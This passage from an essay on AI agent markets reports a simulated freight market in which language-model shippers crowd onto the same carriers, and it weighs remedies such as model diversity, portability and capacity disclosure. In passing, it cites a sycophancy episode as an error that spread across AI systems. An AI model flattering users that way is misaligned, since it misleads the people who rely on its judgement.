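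Users who dislike a platform's rules could also leave. In simulations by Santos and colleagues, letting agents leave partners who cheated was enough to rescue cooperation in some populations. But a seller that leaves Amazon loses every customer it reaches there, and a person who leaves WhatsApp loses a way to reach friends who stay. Changing assistants is easier, since most people can open another app. Meta relied on a similar point when it argued that its rivals did not need WhatsApp, but the European regulator was not persuaded. An assistant inside WhatsApp still has the advantage of being where people already spend their time.

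Concentration also spreads errors, as the sycophancy episode showed. How long a shared error lasts may depend more on the rules of the market where AI firms' agents act than on the number of firms. Researchers can compare the two factors in a simulated freight market.

### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 language-model agents hire trucks from 20 carriers over 30 simulated days. Most runs used GPT-5.4 mini. Each agent had one load to ship a day and a fixed priority, such as low cost or reliability. It saw each carrier's price, customer rating, size and specialty, and ranked its top three. The platform offered the load to these carriers in order until one had room. If all three were full, the load was not shipped and the agent paid a penalty.

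Prices followed demand. If a carrier started the day with price p, the next day's price was

p × [1 + 0.1 × (π − 1)]

within upper and lower limits, where π is the tonnage that shippers had asked it to carry divided by its capacity. A carrier asked to carry three times what it could hold would therefore raise its price by 20% overnight.

The concentration here is among carriers, not AI firms. On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average, and the favourite received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices. Agents had no history to copy, so they must have reached the same judgement separately. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents even had the same favourite in each set of carriers.

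The pile-up eased by the end of the month, when the top three's share (weighted towards recent days) had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% if carriers had been chosen at random. In one run, the favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%. Limited capacity caused most of this dispersal. Full carriers turned loads away, and these went to carriers that had started without any ratings, so newcomers could build a reputation. Prices mainly affected how fast this happened. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up with nearly the same share.

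Shippers paid for this correction, which cost more than avoiding the crowding would have. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and shippers' surplus (what a delivery was worth to them minus what they paid) fell by half.

Some platform designs did avoid it. When each agent saw only ten randomly chosen carriers or fewer, the top three ended with between 26% and 31% of GPT agents' first choices, compared with 43% when agents saw all twenty. Longer lists overlap more, so the same favourite appears in front of more agents. Ezaki and colleagues then kept the full list and changed one other thing at a time:

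| Change to the market | Top three's final share |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Popularity scores on display | 44% |
| Same list order for every agent | 42% |
| Shippers split among GPT, Claude and Gemini | 41% |
| Carriers' remaining capacity on display | 29% |

(The first row averages ten runs, which is why it differs from the 42% above. The other rows average five.) Only the effect of showing capacity was clearly larger than chance. Agents that could see the favourite was nearly full chose another carrier, so requests never crowded onto one. On the first day, two randomly chosen requests went to the same carrier 11% of the time, instead of 31%.

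Replacing customer ratings with each carrier's true reliability made no detectable difference. But in this market, reliability did not affect whether a load arrived, so agents lost nothing by ignoring it. All 50 agents also shared one prompt template, which probably made them more alike than real firms' agents would be, and the carriers set prices by formula instead of trying to win the agents' business. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over to a real market. The ranking of the remedies may carry over better, at least where the danger is crowding.

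### Comparing the remedies

With more providers, agents that meet would less often run on the same model. In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, when agents were rewarded for choosing different names, copies of one model chose the same name 27% of the time and different models did so 8% of the time. If each provider offered a single model, the expected rate would be 27% with one provider, about 14% with three of equal size and 10% with ten. Most of the reduction comes from the first few providers, and because accurate models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, even ten providers' models would still behave alike to some extent.

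The freight market results are less encouraging. When shippers could see all twenty carriers, the top three ended with about 43% of first choices if every shipper used GPT, 51% with Gemini and between 25% and 31% with Claude. The average is about 41%, the same as in the mixed population. Mixing the models therefore seems to have averaged their behaviour with no added benefit from variety, presumably because they all started with the same favourite. Which model the shippers used mattered more than how many models there were. This is a problem for a policy of promoting model diversity, because moving every shipper to Claude would have made shippers' choices of carrier less concentrated but created a monopoly in the supply of AI.

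Open protocols and portability work by making it easier for users to leave a provider. If users could take an assistant's memory with them, their new assistant would have the old one's record of who had kept their promises. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the simulations in which agents changed partners. Open protocols also don't guarantee access to a platform, since Amazon could still identify and refuse an agent that followed a common standard. Easier switching might even increase concentration if everyone moved to the same market leader, as shop owners might after reading a platform's ranking of sellers.

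Deliberate variation gives similar agents a reason to choose differently. In the server experiment, private numbers were enough for some models, while others also needed instructions on how to use them. Different goals may work better than arbitrary numbers. Ezaki and colleagues describe one run of the freight market in which a single carrier kept 58% to 68% of first choices among shippers that prioritized reliability, capacity or specialty. It got none from shippers that prioritized cost, because they kept buying from cheaper carriers. But crowding was worst on the first day, even though the shippers had five different priorities.

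Duties on platforms change what every agent encounters, whatever model it runs on. They can govern entry, as the WhatsApp order does, or the information platforms must provide. The evidence is most direct for a duty to provide information, because showing capacity more than doubled the shippers' surplus, from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit of freight. The figures imply that part of this gain was a transfer from the carriers, although Ezaki and colleagues emphasise that it was not, since the total surplus also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76. The shippers gained 0.22 while the total grew by 0.13, so the carriers' profits must have fallen by 0.09, or about a fifth.

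A platform that took a percentage of each payment might also lose by disclosing capacity. If about nine loads in ten were served at an average price of 0.96 without disclosure, and nearly all at about 0.79 with it, total payments fell by roughly 9%. The platform's earnings would have fallen too, even though the market as a whole worked better. This is an argument for making disclosure a legal duty instead of leaving it to the platform.

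Agents can also check spare capacity easily, and seeing it gives them a selfish reason to go elsewhere. Neither is true of honesty in a prisoner's dilemma. A platform could publish how often each agent keeps its agreements, and other agents could refuse to deal with those that often break them. Testing a duty to publish these records would require a market in which broken agreements cost somebody money, and the freight simulation did not include such losses.
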